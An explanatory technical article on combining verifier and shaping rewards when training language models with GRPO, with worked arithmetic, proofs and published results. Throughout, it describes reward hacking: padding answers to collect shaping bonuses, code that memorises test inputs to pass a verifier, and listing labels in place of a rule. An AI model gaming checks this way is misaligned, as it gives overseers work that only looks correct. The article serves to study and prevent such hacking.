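# Combining a verifier's reward with shaping rewards in language-model training: reward hacking and the choice of schedule

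## Verifier rewards, shaping rewards and the two kinds of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a language model, the behaviour is a written answer. The reward can come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. When a program can check the answers, a simpler method is to give a reward of 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The checking program is called a verifier, and the reward it gives is the verifier reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

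A verifier's reward gives the model only one number per answer, which is not much to learn from, especially when the answer runs to thousands of words. Developers therefore often add shaping rewards (some papers call them auxiliary rewards) for a tidy format, sound intermediate steps or brevity. A model can sometimes collect these rewards without solving the task. Whether a shaping reward steers training away from such gaming or creates a new way to do it may depend largely on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model.

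### How a model learns from a verifier

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, a typesetting command that a program can find by searching the text. The model writes some reasoning and boxes 210. The verifier extracts the contents of the box, compares them with the stored answer and returns 1. If the model had boxed 200, the verifier would have returned 0 however good the reasoning was, because it checks only the boxed answer.

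Code needs a different check, because many programs can solve the same problem. If the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, the verifier runs the function on a set of test inputs. For example, the list 3, 9, 4 should give 4. The verifier returns 1 if every test passes.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning models, used both sorts of check, with boxed answers for mathematics and test cases for programming problems. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds a third sort, checkable constraints on the output such as a required format. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 prompts that included both mathematics problems and constraints of this kind, and gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer.

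In each training step, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the verifier scores them, and an update raises the probability of the answers that scored well and lowers that of the others. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the same text.

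The method can work very well. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a correctness reward and a format reward, without first training it on worked examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The group-relative advantage

A raw reward of 1 does not determine how large an update should be. A correct answer provides much more information when the model nearly always fails the problem than when it nearly always solves it. Algorithms therefore convert the reward into an advantage, a number that sets how much an update raises or lowers the probability of an answer or token (a word or piece of a word). Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, trains an extra network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with the prediction. This network is typically about as large as the model itself.

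*DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. Its algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. (*DeepSeekMath* leaves ε out of its formula, and its own runs took their rewards from a trained reward model; with a verifier the calculation is the same.)

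Take four answers of which one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Leaving out the tiny ε, the correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with three in the denominator instead of four gets +1.5 and −0.5.)

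Mroueh gives the general form. If a fraction p of the answers pass, each correct one has advantage √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). For groups of four:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none present |

So GRPO gives the most weight to responses whose outcome is rare in their group, such as a single success on a hard problem or a single failure on an easy one.

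### What the verifier reward leaves out

The top and bottom rows of the table are tied groups, in which all answers receive the same verifier reward. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. Ties are common on hard problems, where learning would be most useful. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the group holds G independent answers, the chance of a tie is pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. With 16 answers per question, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a tied group about 85% of the time.

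The other gap is within a single answer, where GRPO gives every token the same advantage. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that when a solution sets the problem up correctly but gets the last step wrong, the update makes the good steps less likely along with the bad one. Similarly, if a solution makes two mistakes but reaches the right number by luck, the update reinforces the mistakes. Over enough samples this should partly average out, since good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, but generating those samples costs money.

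Shaping rewards can address either gap. If two answers both fail the verifier but one gets further, a reward for partial progress separates them, and the group produces an update again. But that update comes from the shaping reward alone, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can largely cancel the effect of the small weight the developer gave it. If a reward varies within an answer, the good steps and the mistake can receive different credit.

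Developers can also deal with ties without giving the model a new way to earn reward. They can discard tied groups, or choose prompts that the model should solve about half the time, as Singh and colleagues do in some of their runs.

### Kinds of shaping reward

Shaping rewards differ in how much text they score and where the score comes from. They may score a token, a step or the whole answer. Rewards for tokens and steps are also called dense rewards. The score may come from a fixed rule, a trained model, sampled continuations or the model's own probabilities. Most combinations are possible, and researchers have tried many of them.

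Shaping rewards based on fixed rules usually score whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* uses one such rule to reward the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Another rewards the model according to the share of words in its reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek-AI added this rule because the model had mixed English and Chinese, and accepted a slight loss of performance. Shaping rewards also appear under other names and can be negative. *Tulu 3* lists among its implementation details a penalty of 10, as large as the reward for a correct answer, for any answer that does not end properly within the length limit.

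A trained model can also score whole answers. *Tulu 3* tried adding a general reward model's scores to the verifier reward, but the verifier reward alone did better on grade-school mathematics, and the added scores seemed to introduce noise.

Trained models are more often used to score steps, and are then called process reward models. *DeepSeekMath* shows one way to turn the step scores into advantages, which is to normalise them across the group and then give each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If an answer has three steps with normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1, the tokens in the first step get +1, those in the second get 0, and those in the third get −1. The third step, which contains the error, gets the lowest advantage, but the error also lowers the advantages of the earlier steps. *DeepSeekMath* used the step scores in place of a score for the whole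 answer, whereas a shaping reward would be added to that score.

Sampled continuations can be used to score steps without a separately trained scorer. Singh and colleagues cut each answer at five fixed positions, have the model finish the solution several times from each cut, and measure how often it reaches the right answer. Each segment's reward is the change in that success rate from its start to its end. If two of four continuations succeed from the start of a segment and all four from its end, the segment earns +0.5. The estimate depends on the verifier, which judges every continuation, and the method requires generating much more text.

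The last group of signals comes from inside the model being trained. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) supervises the reasoning process using changes in the model's own beliefs along the way, instead of a trained process reward model. Other methods use the probability of the chosen tokens, or the entropy at each token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These signals take little compute, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *RLFR* that a model rewarded for its own confidence may learn to exploit that confidence instead of reasoning better.

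Their own method does not fit neatly under any one source, because its score depends on both a trained network and the model's internals. It trains a small network on the model's hidden states, the activations behind each token, and penalises tokens whose states stray far from those of a reference set, such as correct answers. The score is applied at the token level. Each token's advantage is the verifier's advantage for the whole answer plus a sum of the token's own score and later tokens' scores, with more distant ones counting for less.

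The source of a reward determines what a model can exploit. Once a model fully satisfies a rule about tags, it has nothing more to gain from that rule. A trained scorer makes errors, and a long training run is in effect a search for them. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

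### Two ways to hack a reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that makes the real result worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, which distinguishes the proxy reward that training raises from the true reward that the developer cares about. The proxy is hackable if one policy (in effect, one version of the model) has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward.

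The definition compares two measures, but training with a verifier and a shaping reward involves three: the shaping reward, the verifier reward and performance on the task the developer intended. A model can therefore increase the shaping reward without increasing the verifier reward, or increase the verifier reward without getting better at the intended task. In the literature, "reward hacking" may refer to either.

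**Gaming the shaping reward** means raising the shaping reward at the expense of the verifier reward. In an invented example, a developer wants the model to check its work on mathematics problems and adds 0.2 to the reward for every line that begins with "Check:". A correct solution with one such line scores 1.2. Another answer contains ten of these lines, hits the length limit before giving a final answer, and scores 2.0, none of it from the verifier. If the other two answers in the group are wrong and score 0, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.85, so the correct solution gets an advantage of +0.47 and the padded failure +1.41. GRPO therefore reinforces the padded failure three times as strongly as the correct solution.

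The classic case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent would rarely reach a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

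Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a small example to show how a shaping reward can go wrong. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction gives an extra 3. A move forward is then worth +2 and a move back −1, so any loop with as many moves back as forward gains 1 per pair. An agent that circles for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back removes this gain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack this symmetry. They generalized the symmetry as potential-based shaping, in which the shaping reward is only the change in a score assigned to each state.

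The reward for the ten "Check:" lines has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward. The developer rewards every sign of progress and deducts nothing when no progress follows.

**Gaming the verifier** means producing answers that the verifier accepts even though they fail the intended task. For example, if the verifier tests the second-largest-number function from earlier on three lists, the model can write a function that recognises those lists, returns their expected values, and returns 0 for everything else. This function passes all the tests and gets a verifier reward of 1, with no shaping reward involved.

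Moya and colleagues cite a case from inductive reasoning, where a model sees labelled examples and must state the rule that explains the labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, and the verifier accepted the list because it checked only whether the examples were labelled correctly.

In a milder case, Singh and colleagues used a default verifier that read the boxed answer or, if there was no box, the last number in the text. Models gradually stopped boxing their answers during training. Few people would call this cheating, but it has the same cause, which is that training keeps only the behaviour the verifier requires. A strict verifier that ignored unboxed answers removed the drift without lowering accuracy.

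The two kinds of reward hacking look different in a training log. When a model games the shaping reward, the total reward climbs while the verifier reward stalls or falls, which a developer can see by plotting the two separately. When a model games the verifier, the verifier reward itself climbs. Moya and colleagues point out that the training objective depends only on how often the verifier accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A rising verifier reward is therefore good evidence that the model isn't gaming the shaping reward, but very weak evidence that it isn't gaming the verifier.

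A remedy for hacking of the shaping reward may not prevent hacking of the verifier. The developer who rewarded "Check:" lines could reward them only when the verifier accepts the answer, which is known as gating. A wrong answer padded with these lines would then earn nothing, but the function that recognises the three test lists would still pass and receive any gated bonus too. Annealing lowers the weight of the shaping reward over training, usually to zero. This removes the incentive to pad later in training, but not the incentive to memorise the test lists. Even if a shaping reward is proven to leave the best policy unchanged, that policy is only the best under the existing verifier and may still rely on memorised test cases.

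Conversely, a larger set of hidden tests would catch the memorised lists but not the padding. The two problems can also interact. A penalty on code that contains the expected outputs is a shaping reward meant to discourage gaming of the verifier, and it might work. But a bonus for short programs, added for unrelated reasons, could make memorising three outputs more rewarding than writing a long program that solves the task.

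## Proofs that some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a developer adds 0.2 for every step that a process reward model approves. A correct answer with two approved steps gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A wrong answer with ten approved steps gets 2.0, so the language model does best under this reward by writing long, plausible solutions, whether or not they are correct.

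A smaller bonus doesn't remove the problem. At 0.01 per step, a wrong answer still earns more than the correct one if it has over a hundred more approved steps, and a long chain of reasoning can contain that many. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists summing step rewards as a primary cause of this kind of hacking. A developer could instead give a one-time bonus for each milestone. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for small grid worlds. They note that one-time bonuses stop the accumulation but can still change which policy earns the most.

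Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping rewards never change which policy is best. Their theorem underlies nearly all later guarantees, including those for process reward models.

### The potential-based theorem

The theorem concerns an agent that, at each step, takes an action in its current state s, receives a reward and moves to the next state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

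The developer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a move is the change in potential, with the discount applied to the new state:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with or without F, whatever numbers the developer chose for Φ.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation. Over n moves, from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

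[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁). Every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which mathematicians call telescoping. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. If the process runs forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Shaping then shifts the returns of all policies from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

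Klassen gives a second proof of the same result. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of that equation turns it into the equation for the shaped problem, so in any state the value of every action falls by the same Φ(s). This holds for every policy, not just the best one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Multiplying the shaping reward by a constant λ doesn't affect the result, because λΦ is also a potential. A later section covers weights that change during training.

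Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any shaping reward outside this family changes the best policy in at least one environment. A developer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore be sure of leaving the best policy unchanged only by using a shaping reward from this family.

Because the theorem holds for almost any potential Φ, the potential can come from an unreliable source. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a language model's estimate of progress as the potential. They checked the theorem in a three-state environment by computing the value of each of its four policies under four sets of potentials. The same policy had the highest value every time, even when the potentials were misleading and 10 to 20 times as large as the reward.

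### The state in which an episode ends

Because answers end, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not disappear. Grześ shows how this can change the best policy, using a choice between two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of zero, the shaped reward is 100 + 9 = 109 for the first and 900 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state that gives no reward. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

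His remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. The last move then cancels all the potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives this rule as the only requirement on Φ when episodes are finite.

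The leftover term is easy to overlook. Hounwanou and colleagues' proof assumes that it vanishes. In one of their checks, every state has a potential of 1, including the terminal state. If the term had vanished, the value of the best policy would have dropped from 0.90 to −0.10, but it dropped only to 0.71. The difference between these two results, 0.81, is exactly the leftover term γ²Φ(s₂) for two moves with γ = 0.9. The term did no harm in such a small environment.

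A nonzero potential at terminal states could do a lot of harm in text generation, because every finished answer is its own terminal state. Suppose a developer uses a process reward model's score as the potential and forgets to set it to zero at the end. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of the prompt, so the model gets a bonus for any finished answer that the process reward model scores highly.

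### Potentials in text generation

A language model fits the theorem's framework neatly. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Developers usually leave out the discount, so γ = 1. With a potential of zero for every finished answer, the formula for the shaped return becomes very simple:

sum of shaping rewards = −Φ(prompt)

The sum is the same for every answer to that prompt, however long the answer is and whatever the scorer thinks of it.

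In the opening example, suppose the potential is 0.2 times the number of approved steps so far. In the wrong ten-step answer, the first nine steps receive 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total, and the tenth ends the answer and receives −1.8. In the correct two-step answer, the first step receives 0.2 and the second receives −0.2. The totals, including the verifier reward, are now 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the correct one.

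The effect of potential-based shaping in GRPO depends on where the developer adds the rewards. If the developer adds their sum to the reward for the whole answer, every answer in the group shifts by −Φ(prompt). The group mean shifts by the same amount and the standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage is the same as it would be without shaping. Groups whose answers all had the same reward remain tied. The shaping reward is safe here because it has no effect on training, so running a scorer to compute it wastes compute.

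The alternative is to credit each token only with the rewards that come from that token onward. The shaping rewards then telescope from the token's own position, so a token that follows the text s receives the verifier reward minus Φ(s). Statisticians and engineers call such a subtracted number a baseline. It depends on the text before the token but not on the token itself, and this is why it does not bias the update. The update pushes the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its credit. Averaged over all the tokens a that the model π might have chosen, the baseline contributes

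Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

A good baseline still helps by making the updates less noisy. For example, a wrong answer in three steps might have a potential of 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 after the first step and 0.1 after the second. With these potentials as baselines, the three steps receive credits of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.1. The second step gets the largest penalty because it turned a promising solution into a nearly hopeless one. The first step loses 0.5 in this answer even though it was good. But if the potentials are accurate, 90% of the answers that begin this way turn out correct, so the step's average credit is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The extra network in proximal policy optimisation also serves as a baseline.

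Normalisation in GRPO can undo the cancellation. If a developer normalises the potential-based rewards across the group before summing them, as *DeepSeekMath* did with its step scores, subtracting a common mean from every step can make the sum depend on the number of steps again.

Even a perfect baseline cannot help the model learn to solve a problem that it never solves. If every sampled answer fails, the credits are no longer all zero, so the tied group produces an update. But these updates average to zero over many samples, so they don't consistently move the model towards the steps that the scorer rates highly.

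Researchers invented potential-based shaping to speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent that starts with the potentials built into its estimates of how good each action is. Shaping therefore gives an agent that keeps these estimates a head start. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so there is nothing for the potentials to initialise.

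### Converting the scores of a process reward model

A process reward model's scores are not usually differences in a potential, so a developer who wants a guarantee that the best policy is unchanged has to convert them. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt called Delta. Each step receives its own score minus the next step's score, and the final step receives only the verifier reward. If a token is credited with all the rewards from its own step onward, every score cancels except its own step's.

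Delta stops the model from earning more by writing more. In the opening example, the wrong ten-step answer now earns 0.2 and the correct two-step answer 1.2. But the total still includes the score of the step the model has just chosen, so that score can still change which step the model learns to prefer. Suppose scores count as much as the verifier reward. One step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, and another scores 0.2 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. On average, the first earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the second 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the model learns to take the worse step.

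*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapted two stricter conversions from research on game-playing agents. The first, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), originally added each shaping reward when it occurred and subtracted it exactly once later. In the version for language models, the developer subtracts the answer's mean step score from each step's score. If four steps score 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, the mean is 0.15 and the converted rewards are +0.05, +0.05, −0.15 and +0.05. Converted rewards always add up to zero, so the total for any answer equals its verifier reward.

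The second conversion, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), uses the verifier's verdict directly. Let M be the highest sum of step scores among correct answers to the prompt, or zero if that sum is negative. ADOPS raises the step-score sum of every correct answer to M. If a wrong answer's sum reaches 1 + M, ADOPS lowers it to just below 1 + M. A correct answer also receives a verifier reward of 1, so every correct answer has a total reward of 1 + M and every wrong answer has less.

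The totals for the opening example are:

| Treatment of the step scores | Wrong answer, ten approved steps | Correct answer, two approved steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added as they are | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Delta | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| GRM | 0 | 1 |
| ADOPS | just under 1.4 | 1.4 |

The converted rewards in the GRM row add up to zero, so they have no effect when the developer adds them to the reward for the whole answer. They matter only if each step gets its own credit, and then the mean is a problem because it depends on steps the model has not yet written. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the original GRM guarantee under the condition that no shaping reward depends on later actions. Forbes and colleagues drop a condition of this type and prove that the best policy stays the same. Their result is clearly right for the total reward of a whole answer,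 but it may not apply to credit computed from each step onward.

Suppose the model has written ten steps, none of them approved. If it finishes with a correct answer in one more unapproved step, the mean score is 0 and it receives 1 from that point on. If it instead writes thirty approved steps that end in a wrong answer, the mean score is 0.15 and those thirty steps receive 30 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 1.5. The balancing deduction of 1.5 falls on the first ten steps, so an update that credits tokens only with later rewards never counts it against the padding. Giving each step's score as the step is written and deducting the sum at the end would avoid this, because these rewards come from a true potential.

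Forbes and colleagues tested the conversions on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 stored answers to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Each line of reasoning has a label of good (+1) or poor (−1), and each stored answer has a label for whether its final answer is correct. For each question, they computed the total reward of every stored answer and identified those with the highest total, including ties. The table gives the results as percentages of all answers.

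| Reward | Correct and on top | Correct but not on top (false negatives) | Wrong but on top (false positives) | Wrong and not on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The 44.8% for the original reward includes correct answers that lost only to other correct answers with more approved lines. Those losses change which answer is best but don't reduce the verifier's reward. The 3.2% is more worrying because it counts wrong answers that ranked first. Only 10.6% of answers ranked first under the original reward, so about 30% of those were wrong. Delta produced many more ties for first place, and about 21% of its first-place answers were wrong.

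The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from how the two methods work, so the test could hardly have come out differently. It is good evidence that the raw scores contain an incentive to write wrong answers. But because the test re-scored stored answers and trained no model, it doesn't show how quickly a model in training would find that incentive, or whether a model learns anything useful from the converted scores.

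Gating offers a simpler guarantee. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proves that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one if the bonus is never negative and only answers the verifier accepts can earn it. The comparison leaves out the format penalty on the correct answer, so a large enough penalty could still make a correct answer earn less than a well-formatted wrong one.

A guarantee that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one is also weaker than the potential-based theorem, which preserves the ranking of whole policies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model can choose between two methods. One works 90% of the time and earns no bonus, while the other works 60% of the time and earns a bonus of 1 on each success. The average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the less reliable method earns more on average even though the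 guarantee holds. This conflict between reward and accuracy arises because real models make mistakes, and it would disappear for a model that could find a correct answer with a bonus every time.

### The best policy and the path towards it

All these proofs are about which policy or answer earns the most reward. A real training run stops long before the model reaches the best policy, and a shaping reward that leaves that policy unchanged can still cause bad updates during training.

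ADOPS provides an example. If a group contains the two answers from the opening example and two wrong answers with no approved steps, the four totals are 1.4, just under 1.4, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the padded wrong answer almost as strongly as the correct one. The correct answer is still the best, but the margin is so small that it would probably have no noticeable effect in a finite training run.

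Potential-based rewards can also mislead an agent temporarily. The agent loses all its accumulated potential when an episode ends, so if that potential is larger than the reward for success, the last move of a successful episode has a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap their potential at 0.9 when the reward for success is 1. The theorem does not require the cap, but without it the agent has less immediate reason to finish.

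In an earlier paper on game-playing agents, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much guaranteeing an unchanged best policy can hinder learning. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. When they deducted the whole bonus at the end of each episode, which preserves the best policy, the agent never scored a point. The deduction must offset the discounting of everything before it, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it would be about 23,000 times the discounted bonus. Text generation without a discount does not have this problem.

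The discount is not the whole explanation, because GRM did significantly worse than the unprotected bonus even with a delay of one step. ADOPS did better than GRM, and a variant that phased in the correction during training also beat the unprotected bonus. Methods with the same guarantee can therefore perform very differently.

An older case suggests that it may be hard to guarantee an unchanged best policy and still speed up learning. Dynamic potential-based advice learns a potential from any advice, and its inventors claimed that it left the best policy unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the proof was flawed and that the method could lead an agent to a worse policy. Once the method was corrected, good advice no longer made the agent learn faster.

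Hounwanou and colleagues prove that a language model's progress scores cannot change the best policy. They leave the separate question of whether the scores speed up learning to future experiments.

The other limit is that the shaping rewards these proofs cover preserve the verifier's optimum even when the verifier is wrong, a problem that a later section examines. For example, a process reward model might give low scores to the function that memorises the three test lists. Used as a raw penalty, those scores could make a function that solves the task properly earn more. Converting the scores with a potential or with GRM removes this benefit, because the two functions then have equal totals again.

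## The arithmetic of a small shaping reward in a normalised group

Under GRPO, giving a shaping reward a small weight may not prevent a model from gaming it, even with λ = 0.01, where a perfect shaping score adds only a hundredth as much reward as a correct answer. The advantage depends only on how the rewards in a group compare with one another. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number barely changes them, since the standard deviation scales in proportion. Rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 5.01 therefore produce almost the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

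This property can make a tiny shaping reward very powerful, and it can also make a large one disappear.

### Why the shaping weight cancels in a tied group

Suppose four answers all fail the verifier and a shaping reward scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their total rewards are 0, 0, 0 and λ, with a mean of 0.25λ and a standard deviation of 0.433λ. The advantage of the last answer is

0.75λ / (0.433λ + ε)

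The weight appears above and below the line, so it cancels as long as 0.433λ is much larger than ε. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, give the general formula. If answer i has shaping score bᵢ, and the scores in the tied group have mean b̄ and standard deviation σ, then

Aᵢ = (bᵢ − b̄) / (σ + ε/λ)

The only trace of the weight is in the term ε/λ. With ε at one millionth, as in their runs, the four wrong answers get these advantages:

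| Shaping weight λ | Answer with shaping score 1 | Each answer with shaping score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.0001 | +1.69 | −0.56 |
| 0.00001 | +1.41 | −0.47 |
| 0.000001 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the shaping reward's weight makes little difference until the weight is down to about a hundred-thousandth. Above that, GRPO reinforces a wrong answer with a good shaping score as strongly as it reinforces the only correct answer in a group of four.

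In a mixed group, the weight works roughly as the developer intended. With verifier rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, shaping scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0, and λ = 0.1, the total rewards are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.275 and their standard deviation is 0.42, so the advantages are about +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65. The second answer still loses probability, but a little less than the other wrong answers. Its shaping score puts its advantage about 0.24 above theirs, whereas in the tied group the same score produced a gap of 2.31, from −0.58 to +1.73.

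With λ = 0.01, the score would be worth about 0.02 in the mixed group and still 2.31 in the tied one. Lowering the weight therefore weakens the shaping reward only in groups where the verifier's rewards differ. If every answer in a group fails, the shaping reward still determines the whole update.

A strong update on a hard problem is useful if the shaping score tracks real progress. But the developer can't shrink that update by lowering λ, and nothing else in the group would correct a misleading score. The advantage can also grow with group size. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and only one earns the shaping score, its advantage is +3.87.

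### A bonus too small to change the ranking

One apparent safeguard is to keep the shaping reward too small to lift a wrong answer above a correct one. Gwak and Ritter's experiment meets this condition. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 30 competition problems without giving it the solutions. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the most common answer stood in for the correct one. Answers that agreed with the majority received +1 and the others −1. The majority answers' rewards were then adjusted by at most 0.05 in either direction, based for example on the model's confidence in its tokens. Every majority answer therefore scored at least 0.95, far above −1.

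But if all eight answers agree, only the adjustment varies. When it depends on the answers' confidence ranks and there are no ties, the total rewards run from 0.956 to 1.044. With the standard deviation that Gwak and Ritter use, the most confident answer gets an advantage of +1.43 and the least confident gets −1.43. In a group that splits four against four, with no adjustment, the advantages are +0.94 and −0.94. So a spread of less than 0.09 in reward can give an individual answer a larger advantage, in absolute value, than a gap of 2 does. The limit on the adjustment preserves the order of the rewards but doesn't limit the size of the update.

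This makes their results harder to interpret. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 25.5% with the majority reward alone, 27.6% with the better of the two adjustments, and 26.0% with a random adjustment. The confidence interval for the difference between the better adjustment and the random one includes zero. Some of the gain may come simply from having any update from unanimous groups. Gwak and Ritter propose a stricter control that shuffles the real adjustments among the majority answers, which would keep every advantage the same size and remove only its link to the answer.

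The same arithmetic applies when a real verifier gates the bonus, so that only correct answers can receive it. In a group of wrong answers, the rewards stay tied and the bonus does no harm. When every answer passes, as on easy problems, the bonus has its full effect whatever its weight. A gated bonus for brevity would strongly favour shorter answers on problems the model already solves, and the habit could carry over to problems that need longer ones.

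### The Dark Room experiments

These examples concern single updates. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, followed the effect through 74 whole training runs in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The runs delivered shaping signals in different ways, and Wang registered predictions before they finished.

The main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task and receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained using GRPO with groups of four attempts at each task.

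At every step, the agent also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and the state of a container. A program checked the prediction and gave it an accuracy Φₜ between 0 and 1. The shaping reward was the change in accuracy since the previous step:

λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1

These rewards telescope, so they add or subtract at most 0.1 over a whole episode, a hundredth of the reward for success. They resemble potential-based shaping, but Wang points out that the theorem doesn't cover them because Φ scores the agent's own predictions. The guarantee for finite episodes also requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends, and here it isn't.

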